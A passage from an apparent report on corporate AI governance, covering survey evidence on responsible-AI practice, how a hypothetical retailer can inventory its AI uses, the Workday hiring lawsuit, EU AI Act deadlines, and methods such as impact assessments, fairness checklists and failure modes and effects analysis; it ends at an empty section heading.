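The survey provides direct evidence of the first gap. Some 70% of respondents said their organisation had documented its principles, but only 42% said it monitored and enforced them. The case for the other three relies more on argument. For example, the researchers infer the need for constant monitoring from the risks that worried respondents most, such as inaccurate systems and a lack of human control, but they did not measure how often organisations reassess a system. These gaps are plausible, and the second matches the earlier point about chatbots that change after approval, but the survey does not show how common they are.

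For *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025), Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. Most worked in AI development, as programmers, managers, analysts or testers. Of those with experience of developing AI, 68% said they always or often considered ethical principles in their work. Yet ethical and privacy impact assessments were among the methods they used least, probably because an assessment takes longer than briefly thinking about fairness and produces a document that someone else can check.

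An older survey used a higher standard, whether a company had a comprehensive responsible-AI programme. In 2022 the consultancy BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review surveyed 1,093 executives of large companies in 96 countries and reported that 25% had one (BCG, 2022). VentureBeat reported from the same survey that 52% of organisations had some programme, and that 79% of those programmes were limited in scale and scope. That would leave only about 11% of organisations with a programme without those limits, so the 25% must use a different definition or base.

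Together, the surveys suggest that the answer depends heavily on how much the question demands:

| What respondents said their company had | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| A structured way of managing AI risks | 94% | McGrath and colleagues |
| Defined ethical practices for AI | 58% | McGrath and colleagues |
| An AI ethics committee | 55% | Baldwin and colleagues, about 60 managers |
| Regular ethics audits of AI systems | 52% | Baldwin and colleagues, about 60 managers |
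| Ethical practices built into daily work | 32% | McGrath and colleagues |
| A comprehensive responsible-AI programme | 25% | BCG |

Very few of these companies are "ad hoc" in the sense of having no structured process at all, but about two-thirds of those that McGrath and colleagues surveyed are ad hoc in the sense that ethical checks are not yet part of daily work. Neither finding shows whether a company covers every department. A technology risk process, the most common kind in that survey, may never cover a spreadsheet in marketing, and it may assess reliability and security without considering who could be wronged.

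The figures for managers are also imprecise. With 60 respondents, the margin of error on the 55% who reported a committee would be about 13 percentage points in either direction, even if Baldwin and colleagues had drawn the managers at random. Committees may well have spread since the 2019 survey by Hirsch and colleagues, in which 33% reported committee review, but the difference between the two figures is weak evidence of this because both samples were small and the researchers recruited them in different ways.

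### Do date, sector, country or company size explain the differences?

Much of the difference between these studies' findings comes from when they were done. Volunteers did much of the work in the 2019 interviews, some companies had central programmes by 2022, and about half of the managers surveyed in 2024 reported committees and audits. But in *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Işık and Goswami (2025) drew on interviews with more than 20 AI leaders, ethics officers and senior executives and found that accountability was still ad hoc in most cases. They asked who signs off on a fairness review, who verifies the result, and what happens when somebody raises a concern. A company can test every model for fairness and still have no good answers to these questions. One compliance officer described a checklist that engineers and compliance staff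 go through, with no independent verification. Deng and colleagues would probably count that as a formal process, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

A company's sector affects its written policies more than its practice. Deng and colleagues discuss studies of finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply. Companies in these sectors often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned it to people who knew how to do it, so the testing remained improvised. A regulator who saw only the written policies would think the testing was better than it was.

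The evidence on regional differences is mixed. Deng and colleagues found consistently higher awareness of responsible AI in studies of European practitioners, who often attributed it to the EU's data protection law. Baldwin and colleagues found that Europeans were less familiar than North Americans with most ethical principles, and equally familiar with privacy. Both findings can be true if European awareness is mostly awareness of privacy. The regional difference that Baldwin and colleagues found may also be due to chance. Because they ran 16 statistical tests, they reduced the risk of a false positive by dividing the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 16, to about 0.003. The p-value for region was 0.010, which meets the usual threshold but not the stricter one.

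Smaller companies seem to struggle more, but only up to a certain size. Deng and colleagues report that start-ups find it harder than large technology companies to make room for the work, because they are trying to survive and have no dedicated team. McGrath and colleagues found that organisations with 100 to 499 staff were the most likely to have no structured approach to risk, with no clear pattern above that size. In the survey by Baldwin and colleagues, staff of medium-sized companies knew the principles best, and those in firms with up to five employees or more than 100 knew them least, although this difference too could be chance. The two surveys are hard to compare because Baldwin and colleagues put all companies with more than 100 staff, where 46% of their respondents worked, in one group, while McGrath and colleagues compared organisations within that range.

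Large companies may also have well-developed processes that their developers know little about. Baldwin and colleagues suggest that big corporations hand ethical questions to policy teams, so a policy team may be applying the principles even if a programmer is unfamiliar with them. But if the programmer does not recognise a problem, the policy team may never hear of it.

Respondents' jobs probably also affect their answers. Of the managers in the 2024 survey, 57% called the integration of ethics into their products moderately or extremely effective, and 13% called it ineffective. In many of the interview studies, however, practitioners worried that their checks were turning into box-ticking. Managers may see more of the company than their staff do, but these managers were also assessing their own work.

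### What the evidence cannot show

Nearly all of these findings depend on what people said about their own employers, which could make those employers look worse or better than they are. Varanasi and Goyal asked participants to describe problems they had met, so it is unsurprising that they heard about some. Baldwin and colleagues acknowledge that survey respondents may prefer to appear ethical. They did not mention ethics when asking for consent, so that the survey would not mainly attract people who already cared about it, but respondents could still give flattering answers. McGrath and colleagues kept their survey anonymous, which may have encouraged honesty, but it also meant they did not know the respondents' employers and could not tell whether several worked for the same one.

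The evidence comes mainly from Western companies. Deng and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the United States, saying in one place that 130 of the 161 papers included American participants and in another that about 38% of studies recruited there. The United States is the most studied country by either figure, while only nine papers included anyone from Asia. Most of the papers also concern older kinds of AI that make predictions, such as a CV score, rather than systems that generate text, so they provide little evidence about how companies review chatbots, and less about AI agents.

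Most importantly, having a review process does not guarantee that harm is prevented. In October 2023, New York City published an AI plan with guiding principles and a new official to oversee them. By early 2024, according to Işık and Goswami, the city's chatbot for small businesses was misinforming users about labour law and licences. This case shows why researchers cannot treat a published policy as a sign of good results, though one case does not show that principles are useless. Deng and colleagues cite a precedent in employment law, where companies set up procedures against discrimination and courts accepted them as evidence of care, even when little else had changed.

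Counting reported failures would not solve the problem. *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible* (Sayed, 2022) reports that nearly a quarter of respondents to the 2022 survey said their organisation had experienced an AI failure, but this included mere technical lapses. More seriously, better reviews uncover more failures. In the earlier example, ad-hoc reviews caught about 4 of 20 risky uses, and a process that covered every department caught about 13. A researcher who compared only the number of problems each company reported would conclude that the second company was about three times as dangerous.

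A fair test would have to measure harm separately from the review process. Researchers could compare the same kind of system, such as CV scoring, across companies with different processes. Alternatively, a company could introduce a new process in some departments a year before the others and have outsiders check the systems in both groups. Deng and colleagues call for more research that follows companies over time, and for trials of new methods under real working conditions. Their search ended in August 2025, so newer studies of these kinds may exist. They also warn that researchers still find it hard to reach the people who do this work. A study of harm would also need access to the systems and complaint records.

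## How can an organisation find every use that needs checking?

An organisation can only review the uses it knows about, so systematic identification starts with an *inventory*, a maintained list of all its uses, each with an owner. At the furniture retailer, HR's CV tool and marketing's credit model would each have an entry, whether or not anyone was worried about them. Each entry gives someone the job of asking whether the use is acceptable.

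### Building the list

The retailer first has to decide what to list. Each use needs its own entry, since one product can have many uses. The playbook by Obermeyer and colleagues defines an algorithm broadly enough to cover risk scores in spreadsheets, but read literally, the definition also covers every sales chart, and nobody will keep a list of several thousand charts up to date. A workable rule is to list any system that scores, ranks, predicts, recommends or writes, if its output affects how the company treats people or what it tells them. A model that forecasts how many sofas each warehouse needs would stay off the list until a manager used it to set shifts. Minor uses, such as correcting the grammar of emails, can share one entry per department.

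Each department then names someone to look after its part of the list. A manager who knows the department's daily work will usually do this better than a technician, because it is harder to find out what software is used for than which software the department has. Each use also needs an owner with the authority to switch it off. A central steward merges the departments' lists.

The departments and the steward gather entries from four sources, each with its own gaps:

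- Procurement records show contracts and renewals. They miss free tools, and features that a supplier added after the company signed.
- Software logs show which services staff sign in to, but not why. A log may reveal that HR staff opened a chatbot 200 times last month without revealing whether they were writing job adverts or ranking applicants. Reading what they typed would answer that, at the price of a new privacy problem.
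- Budgets and expense claims turn up subscriptions that a team paid for by card.
- Staff declarations are the best source for purposes. They miss whatever people do not think of as AI, or would rather not admit to.

What staff declare depends heavily on how the question is worded. A recruiter who sorts applicants by a match score may honestly say no when asked "Do you use AI?" She is more likely to mention the score if asked "What helps you decide whom to interview, call back or check first?"

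The steward cannot simply add the sources together, because procurement counts contracts, logs count accounts and staff describe tasks. Suppose that, once the steward has converted everything into uses, the purchasing records and budgets yield 60 and the staff declarations 50, with 30 on both lists. The retailer has found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 uses. It can also estimate how many it has missed, with a method that ecologists use to count animals:

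estimated total = (uses in first source × uses in second source) ÷ uses in both

Staff declared 30 of the 60 uses in the records, or half. If they also declared half of all the uses in the company, their 50 declarations imply a total of 100 (60 × 50 ÷ 30). The two sources together found 80, so 20 are still missing. The method assumes the two sources are independent, which is unlikely. A large official system tends to appear in both, and an employee's free chatbot account in neither, so the true total is probably above 100. The retailer should search where both sources are weak instead of asking the same departments again.

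### A completed record

The entry for the CV tool might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Scoring the CVs of applicants for shop jobs |
| Owner | Head of recruitment, HR |
| System | Match-score feature in the supplier's recruitment software, switched on in March 2026 |
| Supplier's stated purpose | Help recruiters organise applications |
| Actual purpose | Decide which CVs recruiters read first |
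| Effect of the output | Recruiters usually read the top 40 of about 300 |
| People affected | About 9,000 applicants a year, most of whom no recruiter reads |
| Data | CVs and job descriptions; the supplier has not disclosed its training data |
| Found through | Staff declaration; the contract does not mention scoring |
| Legal flags | Employment use, high-risk under the EU AI Act |
| Screening result | Full review needed |
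| Next check | November 2027, or earlier if a listed change occurs |

The two lines about purpose matter most. The supplier's description is accurate, but it omits that the feature effectively rejects 260 people per vacancy. The screening result comes from a short first check that decides whether a use needs a full review, which analyses the risks in detail.

Four changes should reopen the entry before its next check: a new purpose, such as scoring existing staff for promotion; new data, such as recordings of interviews; a new model from the supplier to produce the score; or a new group of people, such as warehouse applicants in another country. The owner will notice a new purpose or group, and IT will usually notice a new data connection. Only the supplier is sure to know about a new model, so the contract has to require the supplier to give notice. To reopen an entry, the owner answers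 the screening questions again and holds a full review only if the answers have changed. If every change required a full review, HR would have to hold one after each model update, which could be every few weeks.

### Six departments

No study has measured which questions departments most often forget. A department could easily miss the questions below because its own targets give it no reason to ask them.

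| Department | Typical use | People affected | Question that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT | Flagging unusual log-ins as possible security threats | Employees and contractors | What happens to someone the system wrongly flags? |
| HR | Scoring CVs | Applicants | Who never reaches a human reader? |
| Marketing | Choosing who sees an offer of store credit | Customers | Why do these people respond to the offer? |
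| Product | A room planner that works from customers' photos | Customers, their families and visitors | Who appears in the data without being a customer? |
| Finance | Deciding who may pay in instalments | Customers who apply for credit | Can a person find out why the company refused, and correct a mistake? |
| Customer service | A chatbot that answers questions about refunds | Customers, including some in difficulty | Who gives up without complaining? |

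The IT department's own software deserves a closer look than it usually gets. IT often runs the inventory, so its staff are used to asking about other departments' software and may see their own as background infrastructure. But a security tool that has learned normal working patterns may repeatedly flag a night-shift worker or a parent who logs in at odd hours, and a manager may see those flags.

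Sorting the entries by the people affected, instead of by department, can reveal problems that no single owner would see. One customer might receive a credit offer from marketing, fail finance's check when she applies, and then argue about it with the chatbot. The entries for the website's job adverts and sofa adverts would also be next to each other, so someone might ask whether the two compete for the same banner.

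### Suppliers, and the case against Workday

Much of a company's AI arrives inside software it already has. For example, a supplier's update may add a ranking feature to an applicant database, and a recruiter may switch it on while the procurement file still describes the software as a database of applicants.

A lawsuit in California shows how hard it can be to establish afterwards whom such a feature affected. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, job applicants allege that the AI in Workday's recruitment software discriminates by race, age and disability, among other grounds. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of the company's latest court filings. The dispute concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an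 application fits a vacancy, and Fetch brings past applicants to recruiters' attention. Workday says that each customer decides whether to switch them on. The plaintiffs' declarations described applications to 112 employers that had enabled at least one of the features and nearly 500 that had not. An inventory that listed only "Workday" would not show whether an employer had enabled any of them.

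The court has not decided whether the software discriminates. So far it has ruled on who can sue whom, and for what:

- The judge rejected the argument that Workday was an "employment agency", since nothing showed that it recruited candidates. She accepted that it could be an "agent", because its customers had plausibly delegated to it the work of rejecting and advancing applicants, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains.
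- In May 2025 she let the age claim go ahead provisionally as a collective action, which applicants aged 40 or over could choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described the legal test at this stage as a low bar. More than 15,000 people have joined.
- In June 2026 she refused most of Workday's request to dismiss parts of the case. Claims under California law can proceed even for applicants who live elsewhere, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designed and ran the tools from its Californian headquarters. On the account of the law firm's podcast, Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the ruling also means that an agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination.

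The plaintiffs now want to sue on behalf of nationwide classes of applicants. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the age-discrimination collective. It calls itself a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions, and says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. The judge will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

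One of Workday's arguments is weaker than it appears. Workday points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from employers with and without the features. But people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected, so they would report these outcomes whatever the features did. A fair test would compare rejection rates by age at the two kinds of employer. Workday says that the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include applicants' ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age.

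Much of the dispute is about facts that an inventory could record. If every employer had noted which features it had switched on, when, and for which vacancies, the parties could at least establish which applicants the software might have scored. It is hard to work this out later because there are so many applications. Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025) reports that, according to Workday, its customers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the period at issue.

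An employer also cannot assume that a vendor's liability replaces its own. The Duane Morris lawyers advise employers to review their rights to audit such tools and the vendor's promises about compliance. For the inventory, the retailer needs to find out from its supplier which features use AI, whether they are on by default, what each one predicts, and how much notice it will get before the model changes. If the supplier refuses to answer, the owner should record the refusal, because a blank field could simply mean that nobody asked.

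### Microsoft's registry

Few companies describe how they keep track of the AI they use, as opposed to the AI they sell. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) is an exception, though it is the company's own account and nobody outside has checked it. Microsoft has added its first "Deployer Chapter" to its internal rules. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system, while a *developer* builds one. The chapter applies when Microsoft deploys other companies' AI applications, either for its employees or on its own websites and products.

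Under the chapter, a team first reads the developer's documentation of what the application is for, where it works and how people might misuse it. The team also checks whether the plan falls into a category that Microsoft restricts, and so cannot go ahead, or one that it treats as sensitive, and so needs further review. Once there is a deployment plan, the team enters the intended uses, the setting and the known limitations in an internal "AI asset registry". It then assesses the deployment's risks, including foreseeable misuse, and records any remaining risks and the reasons for proceeding.

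A registry should record purposes as well as products, because the same product can put different people at risk when it is used for something else. Microsoft's HR department, for example, took AI features from software made for customer service and used them to answer employees' questions about benefits and company policies, with a knowledge base covering 120 countries. The people at risk were now employees, whose personal data was sensitive and who were less free than customers to go elsewhere. HR restricted access to the data and had human advisers check and finish each reply. It reported handling 20% more cases.

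The marketing department built a web agent that answers customers' questions about products, prices and licences. The agent links to its sources and can hand customers over to staff. Microsoft reports that the agent has increased product sign-ups and reduced the number of chats that need human support. The drop in chats is ambiguous, because it could come from customers getting good answers or from customers giving up.

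Neither example tests the new chapter, because both tools are Microsoft's own and fall under its rules for developers. Both are also fairly low-stakes, since neither is used to decide whom to hire or who gets credit. Microsoft says that it follows consistent practices for its own and other companies' AI, but its chapter on internal use does not give the number of registry entries or explain how the company looks for unregistered tools. Looking for them matters because teams make their entries once they have a deployment plan, and an employee who opens a free chatbot in a browser has no such plan.

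### Tools that nobody bought

Suppose one of the retailer's shop managers pastes notes about her staff into a chatbot on her own phone and asks who deserves a bonus. The company has no contract, invoice or log that would reveal this. Only the manager can report it, and she will not if she expects a reprimand.

An amnesty is likely to find more uses than a ban, which will make staff less willing to declare what they do. For a month, say, anyone can declare a tool without punishment, and the company either approves it, offers a safer equivalent or explains why the use has to stop. The amnesty needs limits, since an employee who used a tool to harass a colleague should not escape discipline by declaring it. If the company stops most of the declared uses and provides no alternative, few people will come forward the next time.

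Agents that staff build themselves are harder to list, because an employee can make one in an afternoon and change its purpose with a sentence. The retailer's finance assistant might build an agent that chases companies for late invoices, then extend it to customers who have missed an instalment. The agent would then be writing to people who may be in debt, although the retailer had not bought or launched anything new.

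One technical answer is to give every agent an identity, as companies do with employees' accounts. Microsoft describes a system in which each agent has a verifiable identity, and rules determine which tools and data it may use and when it needs approval. Administrators can block an agent or withdraw its access. Microsoft sells such tools, so it has an interest in recommending them, but the idea does not depend on one supplier. Like software logs, such a system can show an administrator that the finance agent reads the customer database and sends emails, but not that it has begun to press people for money. The company therefore has to ask the builder to state the agent's purpose at registration, and ask again when the agent gains access to new data or starts to contact new people. The system will still miss agents that run on personal accounts, so the amnesty should cover them too.

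### Deciding the scope in a decentralised company

The retailer can at least tell all its departments to use one form. A company whose divisions run themselves may be unable to do this. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) reports this problem at the drug company AstraZeneca. Mökander and Floridi followed the company for 12 months as it prepared for and went through an ethics audit. An outside firm carried out the audit in late 2021 to check whether AstraZeneca's practices matched its own ethical principles.

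AstraZeneca had over 76,000 employees, and its business areas operated independently. It had published its principles in November 2020, and let each area choose how to govern AI as long as it followed them. It supported the areas with four company-wide measures: a central document that turned the principles into more concrete requirements, a playbook for staff, an advisory service together with a board for high-risk cases, and the audit.

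Mökander and Floridi conclude that the main difficulties were familiar from corporate management: agreeing on common standards, deciding what the audit should cover, getting staff to change how they worked, and measuring results. The scope may have been hard to settle because AstraZeneca used AI to search for new drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects, but had also long relied on statistics to test whether drugs work. If one division counts a statistical model as AI and another does not, their lists of AI uses will differ even when their practices are identical.

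Local control has advantages, since a research laboratory and a sales office face different risks. A company can leave divisions most of this control by centrally fixing only the definition of a use, a few compulsory fields and the events that reopen an entry. The divisions can add their own fields and decide how to collect the information. The centre should also decide who owns a use that two divisions share, because otherwise each may reasonably expect the other to list it.

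The study covers one company that had volunteered for an audit, in a heavily regulated industry with established processes for managing data and quality. Other decentralised firms may find it harder to identify every use that needs checking. The study also predates the spread of AI agents, which staff in any division can now build without central approval.

### What the law adds to the list

The European Union's AI Act gives companies a legal reason to record what their AI systems are for, because it classifies many systems by purpose. Its Annex III lists high-risk purposes, including employment, education and credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. Software that sorts CVs is on the list, but the same technique would not be if it were used on product reviews.

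The EU postponed several of the Act's deadlines in July 2026, so older guides give the wrong dates. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* give the dates now in force:

- Duties of transparency, which cover chatbots among other systems, have applied since August 2, 2026. Providers whose systems generate text, images, audio or video and were already on the market have until December 2, 2026 to meet one of these duties, on marking such content.
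- The rules for high-risk uses in Annex III apply from December 2, 2027.
- The rules for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws apply from August 2, 2028.

A system on the EU market before the December 2027 date comes under the Annex III rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. If the retailer recruits in the EU, its inventory therefore also needs to record when its CV tool went on the market and what has changed since. An older, exempt tool can harm applicants as much as a new one.

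Some duties fall on deployers as well as developers. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the EU's original AI Act, explains that a deployer must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system to judge people's creditworthiness or set the price of their insurance. Public authorities must do so for high-risk systems more generally. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, which they can hardly do without knowing which staff use it.

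The same amendment helps with a conflict between privacy and fairness by giving deployers a legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The processing must be strictly necessary and have safeguards. The retailer could use this legal basis to check its CV tool for bias, although the amendment does not require it to.

The Act is a poor guide to what else belongs on the list. The retailer's marketing model does not assess creditworthiness, so it probably falls outside the high-risk category even though it may lead people into debt. When the Act was still a draft, Mökander and Floridi pointed out that it would not class most AI systems as high-risk. A company that lists only what the Act classifies as high-risk will miss other uses that need checking.

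The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, goes further in its voluntary *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026). The guidance covers companies that use AI as well as those that build it, and advises them to develop an initial understanding of all their uses, for example in HR, marketing, sales, customer service and procurement. A company that cannot examine every system in depth can screen all new ones with a short questionnaire and examine in depth only those that show signs of high risk. The OECD also recommends revisiting the results regularly and after significant changes, such as a move into a new country, a restructuring or a new law. Its list of possible risks includes interactions between AI systems, which is another reason to sort the inventory by the people affected.

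All OECD member countries, 17 other governments and the EU back the guidance, according to the OECD's own introduction, *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*. That gives it some weight with multinational companies, but they can ignore it without breaking the law. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* calls it a useful resource but criticises it for failing to identify the many human and environmental risks of AI. The criticism matters for an inventory because a department that does not know what kinds of harm to look for may list a risky use but mark it as low-risk.

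### Is the existing risk register enough?

Most large companies already keep a risk register, a list of the main things that could go wrong, with an owner for each. Managers can fairly object that a separate AI inventory duplicates this register, that it gives staff another form to fill in, and that the two lists soon stop matching. They can also object that AI gets attention that a worse danger may deserve more. The OECD partly agrees, suggesting that companies adapt their existing records where they can, and that companies that are only users of AI weigh its risks against the others they face. AstraZeneca, too, already had processes for data, quality and product safety when it began to govern AI.

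A risk register lists only the risks that somebody has already recognised, whereas an inventory lists uses, including those that nobody has worried about yet. The retailer's register might well list "discrimination in recruitment", with the HR director as owner. The director could review that entry every quarter, confirm that the company has an equality policy, and never learn that a recruiter had switched on a match score.

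The IT department's list of software, the procurement files and the privacy office's record of personal data are a good starting point because they already contain much of what an inventory needs. A company could add columns for the purpose of each use, its owner and the people it affects, and link the serious cases to the risk register so that directors see them alongside other risks. A firm with five uses could keep all of this in a single spreadsheet.

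A company that believes its current records are sufficient can test this by asking 20 employees from different departments what helps them decide how to treat a customer, a colleague or an applicant, and then looking for each answer in the records. If an answer is missing, such as a match score that a recruiter uses, the company should not rely on those records alone.

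## How can the ethical risks of each use be identified?

The inventory shows the furniture retailer which AI systems it uses and for what, but not how each of them could wrong people. Suppose HR wants to replace the match score in its recruitment software with a dedicated tool that ranks everyone who applies for a shop job. Recruiters would still have time to read only about 40 of the 300 CVs for each of the 30 vacancies a year. HR could look for the risks in six ways:

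| Method | What people do | What it finds well | What it often misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Describe the use, the people affected, the harms and the safeguards in one document | Gaps in what the company knows | Harms that none of the writers think of |
| List of harm types | Go through known kinds of harm and consider whether each could happen | Familiar harms outside the team's own experience | Harms peculiar to the setting |
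| Checklist | Complete set tasks at each stage of a project | Steps that a busy team would skip | Problems that no item covers |
| Hazard analysis | Trace how each step or decision could go wrong | Causes, and places to intervene | Whether the use is acceptable at all |
| Comparison with past cases | Look up what went wrong with similar systems | Faults that seemed harmless in advance | New harms, and harms the victims never discovered |
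| Consultation | Talk to the people affected | Effects that staff cannot see | Effects hidden from those people too |

The impact assessment is also where the company writes down what the other methods find, so HR would start there.

### Writing an impact assessment

Altiorem's *AI governance behind the scenes*, a summary of research involving more than 60 companies, describes four common steps in assessing an AI system. A company starts an assessment, usually because of a legal duty, a new use or a change in design. It gathers information about the system and its setting, weighs the risks against the benefits, then chooses and tests safeguards. Many companies struggle to get the information they need because vendors keep details secret or cannot explain their own models.

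Two official documents give this work more structure. The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It has four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and Map is the one that covers identifying risks. Under Map, a company:

- establishes the context, including the system's purpose, its users, its setting and the laws that apply;
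- categorises the system by its task and method, and records its known limits and how people will oversee it;
- compares its capabilities, benefits and costs with suitable benchmarks;
- maps the risks and benefits of every component, including other companies' software and data;
- describes the likely effects on individuals, groups, communities, organisations and society.

By the end, the company should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. HR could easily forget that the fair comparison for a ranking tool is with what recruiters do now, which may be to read the first 40 CVs that arrive.

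The international standard ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on when to carry out an assessment, who should be responsible, where to set thresholds for sensitive uses, and how to record, approve and review the results. The record should describe the system, its data and model, its setting, and everyone with an interest in it. It should also cover the benefits and harms the company can reasonably foresee, including harms from failures and misuse.

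A company can follow both documents, or complete a template, and still miss a harm, because its own staff have to supply the answers. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, developed one such template with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts. It draws on the EU's AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, a related standard on managing AI. Its five sections cover the use, risks, safeguards, benefits and governance. Staff describe the use by its purpose, technical capability, sector, users and the people it affects. They then sort the risks by whether they come from the technology, from people's interaction with it, or from its wider effects on society.

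To test the template, the researchers filled it in for an app that supports meetings and put the same information into a more conventional report. Eight other practitioners and five compliance experts read both and rated them on 12 statements. They found the new report more complete and broader in scope, but rated the two about equally easy to use. Both reports described essentially the same risks, so the study shows that readers preferred the new layout, not that a team would identify more risks by filling in the template.

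### Prompts from lists of harm types

Staff often think only of a system's users. The practitioners who worked with Bogucka and colleagues struggled to define effects on anyone else. Recruiters would use HR's tool, but it would pose the most risk to people who don't use it.

A list of harm types helps a team to look further. One such list appears in a fairness checklist by Madaio and colleagues, and includes losing an opportunity, getting worse service than others, stereotyping, and being over- or under-represented. HR could consider each type for each group of people and get a table like this one:

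| People | How the tool could wrong them |
|---|---|
| Applicants with career gaps, such as carers and people who have been ill | It ranks them lower for a reason that has little to do with shop work |
| Disabled applicants | It misreads an unusual work history, and they have no other way to apply |
| Applicants who learned English as adults | It treats polished writing as a sign of skill with customers |
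| All applicants | Nobody reads their CV or explains the rejection, and the vendor keeps their data |
| Recruiters | Managers blame them for rankings they had no time to check |

Madaio, Stark and colleagues warn in *AI Fairness Checklist* that looking at each group separately can hide harm to people who belong to several. Suppose the tool puts forward 25 of 100 younger women, 15 of 100 older women, 15 of 100 younger men and 25 of 100 older men. Women, men, younger applicants and older applicants each have a 20% chance of being put forward, but older women have only a 15% chance.

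A fairness list would not have prompted HR to think about the vendor keeping applicants' data. A compliance expert in the template study therefore advised starting with one list and adding items from others, because the lists' categories overlap.

There is little evidence on how much such prompts help. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), which reviews earlier research, reports that few studies have examined structured brainstorming for this purpose. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), teams that worked with AI-simulated stakeholders listed 21.1 risks on average, compared with 15.6 for other teams. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate risks, so the difference came entirely from risks further down the chain of consequences. A longer list is useful only if the added risks are real, which these counts do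 not measure.

### Checklists and the danger of box-ticking

A company can use a checklist to turn prompts into tasks that somebody has to do at a set time. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) wrote an AI fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, which they describe in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. They interviewed 14 people, drafted the checklist, and revised it after each of two rounds of workshops. It covers six stages, from the first idea for a system to changes after its launch.

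The practitioners hoped that a checklist would make it easier to speak up. One said that without a set moment for raising concerns, you could do it only by being "this annoying squeaky wheel". A junior employee who raises a problem because the checklist requires it takes less personal risk.

They also feared that teams would tick the boxes without thinking. One recalled people in software security who had wrongly believed that completing a checklist made them safe. Another expected teams to game any item that set a numerical target. Outside AI, some airline pilots missed critical actions because they skipped or merged checklist items that they thought redundant.

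The research on aviation and medicine that Madaio and colleagues review suggests that staff use checklists more, and more effectively, when they have helped to design them, when the items fit their existing work, and when they complete them at natural pauses. Wording probably matters too. Many AI ethics checklists consist of yes-or-no questions, which make a difficult judgement look like a formality. Madaio and colleagues instead told teams to "scrutinize" their plans for particular harms and to define their own criteria for fairness. HR could replace "Have you tested the tool for bias?" with "Which applicants might rank lower than they should, and how do you know?", which needs more than a yes or no.

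Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) later asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations how they would adapt the checklist to their own work (*Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*). Three had already used it. Adapting it took effort that employers rarely recognised, such as fitting it into an existing privacy review so that staff would not tire of reviews. Some items were hard to turn into tasks. One participant loved the item about who gains or loses power because of a system, but expected colleagues to ask what they should do about it. Several thought the discussion itself was valuable because it taught their teams to notice problems.

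Teams that can adapt a checklist can also remove inconvenient items. One participant wanted to know whether a team could skip stages that were not relevant, and it was often unclear who had the final say. Madaio and colleagues also cite a team that reused a shortened form for describing datasets, and so left out sections that were highly relevant to its new dataset. A company could limit this by making a few items mandatory and having teams give a reason for dropping any others.

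Neither study tested whether teams find more risks with the checklist than without it. The participants may also have been unusually willing to use it. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) notes that people who volunteer to try responsible-AI tools tend to be motivated already. Staff who see the checklist as a nuisance are the most likely to just tick the boxes, and they are the least likely to join a study of it.

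### Failure modes and effects analysis

Safety engineers have a more methodical way to find problems, which they have used since the 1940s. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe the steps of failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). An analyst divides a process into steps, lists the ways each step could fail, and works out the effects and causes. She then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for the severity of its effect, how often it is likely to occur, and how hard it would be to detect. Multiplying the scores gives a ranking:

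risk priority number = severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection

For HR's tool, with invented scores, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Step | Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the CV | The software cannot read a two-column layout, so a good applicant scores near zero | 7 | 5 | 6 | 210 |
| Score it | The model marks down career gaps | 8 | 6 | 8 | 384 |
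| Rank it | Tiny differences in score look like a clear order | 5 | 9 | 3 | 135 |

The two-column layout problem shows the method's strength. This mundane technical fault could deprive someone of a job, but it does not appear on most lists of ethical harms.

Each number is a guess, and the raters in the *Farsight* study hardly agreed on how likely or severe a harm was. Multiplying the numbers can also give a disastrous failure a low priority. A failure with severity 10 that is rare and easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, far below the score for the misleading order of the ranking. HR should therefore examine every failure of severity 9 or 10, whatever its priority number.

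### System-theoretic process analysis

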